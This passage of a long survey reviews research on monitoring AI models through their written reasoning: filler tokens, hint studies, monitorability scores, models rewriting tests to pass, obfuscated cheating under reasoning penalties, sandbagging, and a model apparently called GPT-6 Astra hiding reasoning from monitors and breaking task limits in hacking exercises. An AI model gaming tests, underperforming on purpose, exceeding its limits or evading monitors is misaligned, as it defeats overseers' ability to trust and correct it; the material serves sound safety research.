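Dots make the computation wider but not deeper. The software inserts the same dots whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer. In the terms used by Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰. Written steps can take it beyond TC⁰ because they depend on what the model has already computed.

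Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two early commercial models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with filler than without it. Brauer and colleagues found a clear benefit in later models that had not been specially trained to use filler. In one of their problems, the model must find 3da − 79 given ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21 and other equations. On such problems, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31 to 61 percent and that of Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 percent. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21 to 24 percent. Filler helped only when it came after the question, and dots or ordinary counting helped more than scrambled sequences of numbers or letters.

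Filler can help with these equations, even though they are serial, because a chain this short fits within the model's layers. The equation here goes from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164. To see where the model did this work, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a residual stream from the middle of the model into words as if it had come from the last layer. Without filler, the intermediate numbers appeared at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each number appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler seems to let the model spread one forward pass's worth of serial work across more positions.

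Brauer and colleagues confirmed that the answer depends partly on what the model stores at the dots. They copied the activations at 100 dots from one single-fact question to another. The first question's answer then typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and it became the model's output in 13 percent of cases. Copying activations between equations changed 35 percent of answers but produced the other equation's answer in only 6 percent, so most of the changes were new mistakes.

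Kimi K2.5 can also write the filler itself. When told not to reason in words and shown examples with filler, it did so in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 39 percent, and counting to 25 raised it to 46 percent. A person reading this output would learn nothing about the intermediate numbers.

Someone with access to the activations could learn much more. Brauer and colleagues collected the words that the logit lens found at the filler positions, removed those common to all questions and gave the top 50 to another language model to interpret. The best interpreters identified the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases, without labelled examples. A common reason for wrong answers in two-fact addition was that the activations contained both numbers but never their sum. These tasks had only a few intermediate values, each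 easy to name as a number or a word, and the researchers knew the correct readings in advance.

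## What a monitor can learn from the written reasoning

A long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text a model writes, but that text may omit what an overseer wants to know. A model could write out every calculation without explaining why it used one figure rather than another. Researchers look for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges it in its reasoning.

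### Hints that models do not mention

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompt towards a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to an authority or by putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. The models chose the favoured answer more often and justified it without mentioning the bias.

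Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that had, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

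Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. For each question, he picked a wrong answer at random. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards that wrong answer. If the model switched to the wrong answer, Young counted the hint as influential, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. One hint only changed the order of the options, which is hard to judge from the text, so the main results cover the other five.

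| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

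The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Overall, they acknowledged 69.7 percent of hints, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, acknowledged 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

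DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. When Young used a keyword search backed up by a panel of three models, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

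By a rough keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A monitor that can read only the answers would miss most of these references.

### What an omission shows

If a hint changes a model's answer and the model doesn't mention the hint, the written reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached that answer. The omission alone doesn't show that the written steps are false, that the model ignored them, or that it meant to hide anything.

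Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many hint studies confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A transformer's computation is spread over many positions and layers, so any short account of it has to leave something out. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which failed to mention influential hints at least 80 percent of the time. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one. At least some answers therefore depended on the reasoning text even though it didn't mention the hint.

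Zaman and Srivastava also asked how often a model would mention the hint at least once in several attempts. With the professor hint, the chance of a mention in 16 attempts was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 percent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or hints that marked an option with black squares. They take the improvement from extra attempts as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, since extra attempts should not help if a model never discloses a hint.

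This is a good argument against dismissing written reasoning as decoration. It is less reassuring about monitoring, because a monitor usually sees a single attempt and needs to detect one particular influence. If the text omits that influence, the monitor misses it whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### Rationalisation and computation

In the hint experiments, a model can often use the hint without writing any reasoning first. If the prompt names an answer, the model can choose it in a single forward pass and then write a plausible argument for it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) classes such an argument as rationalisation and distinguishes it from reasoning as computation, where the model needs the text to get to the answer.

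Emmons and colleagues changed earlier experiments to make the behaviour of interest harder, so that the models needed to reason in writing to carry it out. For example, a hint might give the correct option as the result of a long calculation instead of naming it. A model that can't do the calculation in one pass has to work on the hint in writing, where a monitor can see it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability in these experiments as perfect or nearly perfect. The experiments tested whether a monitor could tell what had influenced an answer, and whether a model could hide that it was reasoning about a given topic. In stress tests, models learned to evade the monitor only with substantial help from the experimenters.

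The hint studies show that models can leave an influence out of their written reasoning when using it takes no written work. But a plan to do serious harm may take many steps, and Emmons and colleagues expect such plans to appear in the text because the model needs to write the steps down, as it does for a long calculation. This argument covers only harmful behaviour that is hard for the model, and as models improve, some of that behaviour will no longer need written steps.

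### A score for monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes a common way to measure how much a monitor can learn, using three kinds of evaluation. Intervention evaluations test whether a monitor can identify an influence on the answer, such as a hint. Process evaluations test whether it can identify the steps a model took, such as using a certain theorem. Outcome evaluations test whether it can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

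Intervention evaluations cannot identify which individual answers the hint caused. A language model's word choice is partly random, so it may give the hinted answer in one run and a different one in the next, even if the hint plays no role. Bürger and colleagues point out that always choosing the most likely word does not solve this, because even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter an early word and thereby change the rest of the reasoning. Young ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes he attributed to hints may have been due to chance.

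Guan and colleagues compare rates over many runs instead. Let p₁ be the probability of the target answer when the prompt contains a given attribute, such as a hint, and p₀ the probability when it does not. The share of target answers that depended on the attribute is then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let m be the share of target answers for which the monitor finds, in the reasoning, that the attribute influenced the model. The score is

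score = min(1, m / R)

For example, suppose a model gives the target answer in 60 percent of runs with the attribute and 45 percent without it. In 1,000 runs with the attribute, it gives the answer 600 times and would have given it about 450 times anyway. At least 150 of the 600 answers, or 25 percent, therefore depended on the attribute. If the monitor finds the influence in 30 of the 600 texts, or 5 percent, its score is 30 out of the required 150, or 0.2.

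The real disclosure rate could be even lower. R is a minimum estimate of how often an attribute influences the model's answers, because an attribute can influence an answer that the model would also have reached without it. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a laboratory value whenever it is available. If the model is always right with the value and right half the time without it, R is 0.5, although the value influenced every answer. The score also counts every text the monitor flags as a correct detection, which can inflate the measured disclosure rate.

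A high score is not very informative when the attribute has little effect on the answers. With rates of 31 and 30 percent, R is about 3 percent, so a monitor would get the maximum score by flagging only one target answer in 31. Researchers therefore discard cases where the effect is very small. This leaves a different set of questions for each model, which makes the models harder to compare.

A monitor that flags every text would also get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore multiplies that score by specificity, the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero. The paper also notes that the full metric covers only influences that change the outcome, so it does not count a hint that changes a model's reasoning but not its answer.

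Using these evaluations, Guan and colleagues found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they could see only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer can improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, but it needs more computing power overall.

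These are averages over several kinds of evaluation, and good results in one kind do not carry over to another. A model that reliably mentions a professor's opinion might still leave out its reasons for cheating. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for standards for measuring monitorability and for developers to consider it when deciding whether to deploy a model.

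### Levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues accept that it matters whether a model needs its written reasoning, but they ask what it needs the reasoning for. A model might need to write to solve a problem and still be able to take a particular fact into account without writing about it. They distinguish four levels and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

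| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy, so the text may be a rationalisation |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then allow for age in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for | Age slightly shifts many steps of the reasoning and can't be added at the end |
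| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row, mainly about that property | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. At Level 1, the text can't be a mere rationalisation, because the model could not have reached the answer before it started writing. But only Level 3.m requires the model to spend a continuous stretch of its reasoning on the property itself, and even then it could in principle write unrelated words at the same time.

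To test for Level 1, Bürger and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model then gave the target answer a probability below 1 percent. The tasks had to be hard and have many possible answers, so that the model could neither see the answer immediately nor guess it. One task was to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient, another was to choose among 48 diagnoses based on an interview, and a third was to infer an athlete's Olympic sport from details such as height, weight and country.

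They measured the influence of each fact by removing the sentence that contained it. For each case they generated up to 2,000 reasoning texts with the fact and as many without it, and kept the case only if the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. They used half the texts to select the cases and the other half to calculate the score. Using the same texts for both would have favoured cases where the effect looked large by chance, making the scores too low.

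A language model then read each text that ended in the correct answer and classified every fact as absent, merely mentioned or influential. Only facts used in a reasoning step counted as disclosed, because models often begin by repeating the patient's details and then never use some of them. The classifier's labels matched those assigned by hand in 93 to 95 percent of cases.

### The thyroid cases

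The main results come from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. In the thyroid task, two facts clearly influenced the model's answers, but the model almost never disclosed this. They were the patient's sex and a record entry called "query on thyroxine", which covered whether there was a question over the patient's use of that hormone. In the cases that passed the filters, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers on average, and the thyroxine entry influenced at least 24 percent. The score was close to zero for both.

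Bürger and colleagues selected cases in which the fact made a noticeable difference, so these percentages don't apply to all the patients in the dataset. The 19 percent figure compares prompts that stated the patient's sex with prompts that left it out, so it doesn't measure how differently the model treats men and women. Within the selected cases, though, the result is hard to explain as rationalisation, because the model had almost no chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

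The same problem appeared in the larger medical task, where the scores for age and sex were well below one. Two other shortfalls, for a family history of anaemia and for the host city in the Olympic task, were not statistically significant. In the older kind of hint experiment, two of the other models tested, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, needed their reasoning to reach the hinted answer on some questions, yet did not always disclose the hint on those questions. So rationalisation may not fully explain even the simple hint studies.

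The thyroid task left open the possibility that the model may have done the necessary work in the text and then added the influence of the patient's sex only in the forward pass that produced the answer. That would count as Level 1 but not Level 2.

Bürger and colleagues tested this with an intervention. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, stopped it at up to 20 points and forced an answer at each, which showed when the model had settled on a diagnosis. At that point they added the patient's sex to the prompt but left the reasoning text and its stored activations unchanged, so the sex could affect the answer only through the last forward pass.

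This direct effect was about 7 percent of the total effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have acted earlier, while the model was writing, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. The sample was small, with 13 patient cases for sex and 14 for the thyroxine entry, all with the same thyroid condition.

Researchers do not yet know how a fact can shape the reasoning without appearing in it as a reason. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the fact may slightly bias many steps towards one answer. The model may also use the fact implicitly, for instance by comparing a laboratory value with the normal range for women without saying that it chose that range. Or it may reason about the fact internally and not write that reasoning down. If the influence is a slight bias, even a perfect reader could miss it in a single text, and an overseer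 would have to compare many runs with and without the fact, as the experimenters did.

The experiments were also limited to harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, partly because they needed about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. Bürger and colleagues left specificity out of their score because their method can show that a fact influenced some answers, but not that it had no influence on a given answer. A model that called every fact influential would therefore score perfectly. They also had to assume that a good explanation should include any fact with a sizeable effect on the answers.

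### How this changes the case for monitoring

These results narrow the claim made by Emmons and colleagues without contradicting it. In their experiments, the models probably had to reason at length in writing about what the monitor was looking for, which Bürger and colleagues classify as Level 3.m. In the thyroid task, the model had to reason at length in writing about the diagnosis, but it did not have to spend several steps on the patient's sex, which was the property the monitor was looking for.

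Bürger and colleagues therefore expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, although they haven't tested this. They make exceptions for models that developers have directly trained to satisfy a monitor, models with strong control over what they write, and models whose reasoning is illegible.

The difference matters for cheating on coding tasks. A model may need a long chain of thought to discover that it can't solve a problem honestly. Writing the expected test results straight into the program then takes no further planning, so this cheating is at Level 1 and the text may contain no sign of the decision. An elaborate scheme requires planning, which a monitor is much more likely to see. How far an overseer can trust a monitor therefore depends on how hard the misbehaviour itself is for the model, and the difficulty of the surrounding task is a poor guide to that.

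In practice, monitors have done well on some tasks at unknown levels. Bürger and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), whose monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks. Li and Siegel (2025) had mixed results when they looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. A monitor can check a model's code for signs of cheating, but a sandbagging model's wrong answers differ from ordinary mistakes only in the reason behind them.

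### A wider range of tasks

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on 1,514 problems from 19 tasks in seven categories. Each problem contains a known factor that should decide the model's response. In some tasks, for example, the prompt presents the correct answer as the user's guess, and in others it adds a condition the model must take into account. The monitor checks whether the model mentions this factor and uses it to reach the answer.

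Monitorability was higher when the model had to reason through the deciding factor step by step to produce its response. This result fits the idea that the text is most informative about whatever the model has to work out in writing, and it covers a much broader set of tasks than the medical experiments. But the benchmark does not test whether each model could have answered without reasoning, so it is uncertain which level each task belongs to.

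More capable models were less monitorable, and closed models tended to be less monitorable than open ones. The capability result can fit with the finding that longer reasoning helps monitoring. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, note that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and need less text to correct them, which leaves fewer traces for a monitor to read on the same task.

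*MonitorBench* also includes two stress tests, in which the model is told to keep the deciding factor out of its reasoning. Both open and closed models could lower their monitorability on purpose, by as much as 30 percent in some tasks that did not require structured reasoning about the factor. These tests don't show how often a model would conceal something without being told to.

### The reader's limits

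A low score can mean that the text lacks the information or that the monitor failed to find it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates these two causes using the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X), which measures how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O to someone who already knows the prompt X. If this is zero, reading the text gives the monitor no advantage over reading the prompt alone. Even if it is positive, the text may not help, because a real monitor may extract much less information than an ideal one could.

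This framework assumes that the property of interest depends only on the prompt and the output. That works for checking whether a program cheats on its tests. It works less well for detecting the hidden influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis, since two identical diagnoses can have different causes. A monitor can learn from the written reasoning exactly which diagnosis is coming without learning what caused it.

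*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the text leaves out or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and frontier language models with specially optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks. The researchers built the collection around cases where reading fails, so it gives no estimate of how common such cases are. The results do show that using a stronger model or a human reader as the monitor doesn't always help when the text omits the relevant reason.

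## How training changes the written reasoning, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

How much a monitor can learn from written reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the text of its high-scoring attempts more likely. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, explain why this tends to produce readable reasoning. A model that has learned from human writing will probably reach a correct answer through steps in ordinary language, which training then reinforces. Misbehaviour can become visible for the same reason. If a model has just written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than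 to write a proper solution.

However, nothing in this process requires the text to stay readable. If the score depends only on the final answer, two very different chains of thought that reach the same answer earn the same score. Other pressures can then change the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists penalties on length, accidental pressure from other stages of training, larger models that rely less on written reasoning, and new architectures. Baker and colleagues add that shorter reasoning costs less, and that a company that shows the reasoning to users has to make that reasoning follow its content rules.

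### Catching cheats during training

Baker and colleagues monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained on coding tasks. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it learned two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both were easy to find afterwards with a text search, so the researchers could count how many instances their monitors had missed.

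The monitors were two copies of GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one they monitored. One received only that model's actions and final output, and the other also received its reasoning.

| Way of cheating | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The second monitor caught more cheating than the first and was nearly as precise. About 77 percent of its flags matched one of the two known cheats, compared with 81 percent for the first. Some of its other flags were for different kinds of cheating, such as when the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution in some tasks. Baker and colleagues could not measure how many of these rarer cheats both monitors missed.

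### Penalising the reasoning

If a monitor can spot cheating in the reasoning, a developer might want to lower the model's score whenever it does. But the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag from the monitor subtracts 0.9, and honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. Honest work then earns 0.2 points on average, open cheating earns 0.1, and silent cheating earns 1. Training would first move the model from open cheating to honest work, but once the model happened to cheat silently a few times, training would reinforce that instead.

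Baker and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a less advanced model. The model was able to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the edits. Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more, and a monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught nearly all of it. When they included the monitor's verdict in the reward, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. Later in training, it kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

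They conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as using a slightly less capable model rather than training the reasoning to look good. Even fixing the weaknesses a monitor finds might favour cheats it can't find, though they had no evidence that this had happened.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a language model often grades the attempts. If the grader's input includes the reasoning, the model in training may learn to write reasoning that gets higher grades.

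Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes several such cases. One technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood estimates that someone who knew what to look for would probably have found the larger error by checking 100 random inputs to the graders. Another check is to change only the reasoning in some attempts and see whether the scores change.

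Anthropic's models seem to put less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's do, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main cause. He guesses that the models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on the answers shapes both.

OpenAI later built software to search its past training runs for the same mistake and found it there too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the scores and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also ran experiments that put pressure on the reasoning in other models, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than the released models had.

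Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepts most of this analysis. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models, but he still worries about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 0.0015 percent of all attempts, or 15 in a million, too few to show up in an average. Yet the training may be extensive enough for the model to learn to stop mentioning the wish, with no change in its monitorability score.

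The reviewer estimates about a 3 percent chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. A monitor could probably still catch such a model when it tried to do damage, since its reasoning about the damage itself would be unaffected. But the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals.

### How far models can control their reasoning

A model that can control how it writes its reasoning could mislead a monitor even if nobody had trained it to. OpenAI tested for this ability in early 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters or avoid certain words related to the problem. Its controllability is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

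OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports results for 13 models, with frontier models scoring between 0.1 and 15.4 percent on control of their reasoning. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, but the gains were smaller at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. One model with 7 billion parameters lost more than 90 percent of its score during reinforcement learning.

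Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also ran an automated search for prompts that would give a model more control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. It concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Obeying a rule about lowercase letters is also only a proxy for the ability to hide a plan.

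### What fell in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored much higher than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares texts of similar length. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a prompt told it to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Reinforcement learning had reduced control in the earlier 7-billion-parameter model, but Astra's control increased as this training went on.

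OpenAI also ran its usual monitorability tests, which put no pressure on the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote none. When both models reasoned at similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. One of those two was a set of health questions in which the user's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning appeared to justify them independently.

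A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged hints more often. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid them less skilfully. A monitor with access to everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

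In a second group of tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave. The table gives the share of successful misbehaviour that monitors caught.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | What it said about monitoring | Caught from reasoning alone | Caught from reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Attack a decoy server | A monitor reads the reasoning | Substantially less | 100% |
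| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge | Avoid detection | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Do badly on coding tasks | Avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

In the first of the two tests of deliberate failure, a monitor that read only Sol's reasoning caught it nearly every time. The two results in the last column are lower than one might expect because they come from OpenAI's general-purpose monitor, while the reasoning-only monitor checked specifically for deliberate failure. An attack on a server is also obvious from the model's actions, unlike a deliberately wrong answer.

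Astra was much worse at hiding work that needed long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to do a coding task while secretly solving maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor set to look for unrelated maths always detected it. OpenAI therefore sees no sign that Astra can conceal such reasoning inside text about something else. This result fits the argument from necessity, and it suggests that evasion is mostly limited to misbehaviour that Astra can carry out without writing its reasoning down.

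OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations". That is accurate for the evasion tests, but the drop on the usual tests happened without any instruction to hide. The decoy server test falls in between, because OpenAI ordered the attack, but mentioning the monitor was enough to make Astra write much less reasoning. In some successful attacks, it wrote no reasoning.

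OpenAI released the model partly because it seemed to misbehave less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Part of the decrease could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder for the monitor to detect, although OpenAI expects the most destructive actions to be visible even without the written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found statements that the model was being evaluated in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's. Apollo therefore treats low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence either way.

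Astra's reasoning could still be informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the model in simulated hacking exercises and closely examined a group of runs in which it was likely to exceed the limits of its assignment. Astra discussed those limits in all of these runs and often broke them anyway. AISI could generally follow the raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

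### Answers without any written reasoning

OpenAI has not determined why control increased. It is fairly confident that the reasoning was not graded to any significant extent and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase, although Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped model. OpenAI also found that control rose together with the ability to answer without writing any reasoning.

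AISI measured that second ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, the horizon grew from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports an independent test on 37 benchmarks, using a system prompt from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. The results were very uneven. One benchmark requires a chain of lookups, in which each result determines what to look up next. Astra got every question right, with chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that, when the prompt repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5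 handled three steps of a similar task perfectly and four steps more than 75 percent of the time. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 39 percent. On sudoku, Astra scored only 31 percent and GPT-5.5 only 25 percent.

This unevenness makes a single time horizon hard to estimate. Astra was at least 98 percent accurate on ten benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with enormous uncertainty. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. A reader objected that Astra might do quite well on real two-hour problems, in which case the data support only a lower limit of roughly 8 minutes. The 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate had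 a median horizon of two to three minutes, close to the overall figure for GPT-5.5, but this comparison understates Astra's horizon because it leaves out the benchmarks where Astra did best.

Filler tokens had helped earlier models with equations, and they helped Astra too. Counting to 500 after the question raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

Readers of the estimate disagreed about what such horizons mean for oversight. One argued that a few minutes of unwritten reasoning are enough to consider an escape and pick a harmless-looking first step, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan a real escape past competent monitors, but doubted that monitors would be competent and considered the trend extremely concerning. A horizon measured on maths problems can't settle this, because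 speed at arithmetic may not carry over to planning.

### What developers are doing about it

OpenAI's main rule is not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, and software that searches for accidental grading helps enforce it. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's system cards have reported controllability as well as monitorability. The company also has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning. Redwood warns against relying too heavily on a ban on grading the reasoning, because later models may learn from the outputs of earlier ones and inherit their habits, and training on final answers can change the reasoning indirectly. Either effect could be larger than that of accidental grading.

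A second response is to monitor more of what the model does. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to everything Astra does with tools, including during training and evaluation, and the system can page staff who can stop the work. When it released Astra, OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers' use of tools. In a test where Astra was told to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems, a monitor built for that test and given the whole record caught almost every successful attempt. The monitor OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

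Outside evaluators may have less evidence, because they often receive only summaries of the reasoning. AISI found that up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

OpenAI is also looking for audits that don't depend on the reasoning text, such as monitoring a model's internal activations and training models to confess to misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card does not give the limit.

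Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that chain-of-thought monitoring was valuable but fragile. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues co-wrote the paper. Since Astra, their critics have mostly disputed how long that value will last. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer do the job that developers now give it. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI calls the technique fragile and says it is getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture, but holds that developers can still strengthen it.

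Other critics worry more about competitors. Several safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's choice of architecture could encourage other companies to go further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

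## The J-space, a workspace found inside Claude

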